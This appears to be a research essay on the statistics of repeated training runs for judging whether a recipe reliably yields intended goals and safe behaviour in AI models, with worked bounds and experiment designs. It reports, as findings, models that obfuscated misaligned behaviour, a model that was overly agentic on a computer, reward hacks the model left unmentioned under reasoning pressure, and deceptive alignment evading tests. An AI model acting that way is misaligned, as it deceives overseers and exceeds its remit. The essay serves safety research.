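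Researchers can also repeat fine-tuning on the large model itself. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct and incorrect advice in several fields, with three seeds for each version, and found broad misalignment after the incorrect advice. Such runs capture the randomness of fine-tuning at full scale, but they all start from the same pretrained model and share any effects of chance in its pretraining. Even these repeats can be too expensive. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets but ran each of the 104 combinations only once, so its error bars reflect the choice of test questions and not the full variation between runs.

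A developer who has trained a model only once can compare the last checkpoints of that run, with no extra training, to get a rough idea of which benchmark scores would vary with the seed. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 models with a billion weights, changing only the initial weights in ten of them and only the data order in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between these models also tended to vary a lot between the last checkpoints of a single run (*R*² = 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order). Comparing checkpoints would not show whether a goal depends on the seed if the goal became fixed early in training, because every late checkpoint would have the same goal.

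Developers also test intermediate versions to follow how a model changes. Anthropic tested snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 from various points in training, including versions with and without harmlessness training. In a separate risk assessment, Anthropic reports that previous versions of a model had, in rare cases, actively obfuscated misaligned behaviour. Comparing versions can show when a behaviour appeared or went away, but not how often it would appear in new training runs. The versions may also have had different kinds of training.

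Two snapshots can pass the same tests and still respond differently to further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly pretrained model and trained each on a different kind of text for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. After identical instruction training, the copies scored within about a point of one another on refusal, instruction following and capability.

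The researchers then trained all the branches on the same preferences between answers, which made them refuse fewer harmful requests. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in the branch that had finished on web text and by 24.0 points in the branch that had finished on safety text. This 8.2-point gap had a standard deviation of 0.9 points across three seeds for the later stages. The safety text reduced the drop in refusals only if it came last, which testing the models before preference training would not have revealed.

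Earlier releases are the only substitute that provides several complete runs at or near full size. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) cites experience with the company's previous models as one of several reasons to think that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed in its current ones. Successive releases differ in data, methods and often size, as well as in their random choices. If they all turn out well, that is reassuring in a way that repeated seeds are not, because the recipe has varied too. But if two releases turn out differently, nobody can tell whether the recipe or chance was responsible.

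Releases are not independent draws either, since developers try to correct the faults of one model in the next. Claude Opus 4.6 had about the same overall rate of misaligned behaviour as its predecessor but was more often overly agentic when using a computer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports mixed results on safety evaluations compared with Mythos 5. Anthropic also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment, from very low to low, because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. The *Risk Report* acknowledges that a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale, in which case earlier models' good behaviour would not reliably predict the next model's.

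### How much a handful of runs can show

Suppose that a recipe produces a bad outcome with probability *p*. The chance that *n* independent runs all avoid it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on *p* after *n* clean runs:

*p*_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a single training run shows no sign of an unwanted goal, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of seeds that would produce that goal is still 95%. The bound falls to 45% after five such runs and 26% after ten. Lowering it to 1% requires about 300.

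This assumes that the test always detects a bad outcome. If it does so only with probability *d*, each run appears clean with probability 1 − *dp*, and the bound becomes *p*_max/*d*. If the test detects half of bad outcomes, the bound after ten clean runs is 52%. If it cannot detect deceptive alignment, clean runs provide no evidence about how often deceptive alignment occurs, however many runs there are. The same problem affects a series of releases that have all passed similar tests.

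Detecting rare outcomes takes far more runs. Seeing a one-in-500 outcome at least once with 95% probability takes about 1,500 runs, since 0.998^1,500 ≈ 0.05. One of the 512 agents in the maze experiment had a unique preference, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider such experiments infeasible for frontier models and warn that an explanation of one checkpoint's behaviour might not hold if a developer retrained the model with a different seed.

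A few runs also give only a rough estimate of how much an ordinary score varies. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model with about 35 billion weights to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, which set the order of the data and the starting values of the small set of weights that fine-tuning added. The scores on a reasoning test were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Their standard deviation is 4.4 points, but the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7.

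For an estimate *s* from *n* runs, the ends of the interval are

*s*√((*n* − 1)/χ²),

where χ² takes the values that cut off the top and bottom 2.5% of a chi-squared distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. For three runs these are 7.38 and 0.0506, and the second is so small that the upper end is more than six times the estimate. The same estimate from 24 runs would have an interval of 3.4 to 6.2.

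This uncertainty makes it hard to plan an experiment. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ between two recipes at the 5% level, a researcher needs about

*n* = 2(3.24σ/Δ)²

seeds for each recipe, where σ is the standard deviation across seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and an effect of 3.2 points about 40. But those figures treat 4.4 as the true standard deviation. Across the whole interval for σ, the number of seeds needed to detect the 6.3-point effect ranges from 3 to about 400.

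The interval also assumes that scores follow a bell curve, but two runs near 76 and one near 69 look more like an occasional failure, as the researchers point out. If the run near 69 was a failure, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 1% to 91%.

Other properties barely changed with the seed. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length was between 132 and 152 words. The training examples showed the model directly which language to use, so this consistency is unsurprising. A goal that the training data leave open may not be as consistent across seeds.

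All these calculations concern repeated runs of one recipe, which cannot isolate the effect of a detail that every run shares. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from Google's production models, that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. In that run, the share of reward hacks (shortcuts to a high score) that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Runs with new seeds would have repeated the pressure, so finding its effect requires a comparison with runs that lack it.

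### A crossed experiment

Chang and colleagues came close to the most informative kind of experiment. They took 25 pretraining recipes that differed in their data, with three pretraining seeds each, and gave every pretrained model the same safety training with two seeds, which produced 150 models. The recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in how often a model answered jailbreak prompts, the pretraining run for 32%, and the fine-tuning seed for 19%.

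The pretraining run had much more effect on which prompts a model answered. The correlation between two models averaged 0.984 if only their fine-tuning seeds differed, 0.811 if their pretraining seeds differed too, and 0.779 if the recipe also differed. Whether the recipe or the run matters more therefore depends on the measure, even within the same 150 models. The recipes did not differ in the order of training, and refusing a request is not a learned goal, but the same design would work for studying training order and learned goals.

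An experiment on learned goals could make six recipes from the same data by combining two orders for a pair of fine-tuning stages with three starting points for a fixed amount of safety data. With a budget of 24 runs, a researcher could train each recipe with four seeds, or one recipe with 24.

| | One recipe, 24 seeds | Six recipes, four seeds each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing an outcome that one particular recipe produces in 10% of runs | 92% | 34% |
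| Upper bound on a bad outcome in a recipe whose runs were all clean | 12% | 53% |
| 95% interval for the standard deviation across seeds, as a multiple of the estimate | 0.78 to 1.40 | 0.76 to 1.48 |
| Chance of detecting variation between recipes that is as large as the variation between seeds | cannot test | 73% |

The single recipe is better for a developer who has settled on it and wants to know how reliable it is. The six recipes show whether a different recipe would have changed the goal. If the variation between seeds is similar in every recipe, the six recipes also allow the typical variation to be estimated almost as precisely, because all six groups contribute to the estimate.

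The advantage is easiest to see when the recipe fully determines the goal. Suppose three recipes always produce agents that seek gems and the other three always produce agents that seek lines. Twenty-four seeds of one recipe would all produce the same goal, whereas four seeds of each recipe would produce three groups that seek gems and three that seek lines. If each run's goal were a coin flip regardless of recipe, all six groups would have matching goals within the group in only about one in 262,000 experiments.

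Each recipe's four runs should also separate pretraining from fine-tuning. Two pretraining seeds with two fine-tuning seeds each would do this, and the whole experiment would then need only 12 pretraining runs. More fine-tuning is worthwhile when it is cheap. If pretraining costs *c* times as much as fine-tuning and accounts for a share ρ of the variance between seeds, the most precise average for a given budget comes from fine-tuning each pretrained model about

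*k* = √(*c*(1 − ρ)/ρ)

times. With *c* = 100 and the 73.6% share that Yang and Park measured in their small networks, *k* is about 6.

Branching would show when the goal became fixed. One extra continuation from each of 10%, 50% and 90% of the way through training takes as much compute as 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.5 full runs. Doing this for one run of each recipe would add the compute of nine full runs. A single continuation per point isn't enough to judge any one run, but the researcher could pool the results across recipes.

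Before training any models, the researcher should decide how to measure the goal by naming the candidate goals, choosing situations in which they lead to different actions, and setting a minimum level of competence. Someone who tries 20 independent measures after training has a 64% chance of finding at least one difference that is significant at the 5% level when no real difference exists. Chang and colleagues fixed their predictions, and the rules for interpreting them, before each experiment. Kirouane and Petrocheilos predicted that carefully selected training examples would beat a random sample by more than 2 points, but the actual advantage was 0.5.

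### Do results from small models transfer?

Such an experiment would have to use small models, so its results might not hold for a frontier model. Evidence on emergent misalignment supports this concern. Among the open models in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, training on insecure code consistently misaligned only very large ones, so small replicas would have made the data look safer than they were. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, however, reports no clear relationship between misalignment and size across its eight models. Differences in data and tests may explain the disagreement. Because even the direction of the trend is uncertain, a misalignment rate measured in small models is a poor estimate of the rate in large ones.

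The effects of training order can also fade with longer training. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the benefit of finishing on 500 million tokens of safety text nearly disappeared when they followed about 4 trillion other tokens instead of 49 billion. A small experiment with short pretraining could therefore exaggerate how much the last part of pretraining matters.

The influence of the pretraining run has been steadier across the sizes that Chang and colleagues tested. Changing the pretraining seed lowered the correlation between models by 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. These sizes span only a sevenfold range, which is a slim basis for predictions about models hundreds of times larger.

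Researchers can test whether results transfer across model sizes by using smaller models to predict the results of larger ones. Heineman and colleagues used models with 60 million to 750 million weights to predict how 25 pretraining datasets would rank at about a billion weights. The predictions were more accurate on benchmarks where the differences between models were large compared with the noise (*R*² = 0.63). Researchers studying goals could measure the effects of recipe and seed at several small sizes and publish a prediction before training the next size up.

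The frontier model can then provide one more test of the extrapolation, but the two possible results are not equally informative. Suppose extrapolating from the small models gives a 95% chance that a full-size run will pursue the intended goal, while someone who distrusts the extrapolation puts the chance at 50%. If the model pursues the intended goal, the evidence favours the extrapolation by only 1.9 to 1. If it competently pursues a different goal, the evidence counts against the extrapolation by 10 to 1.
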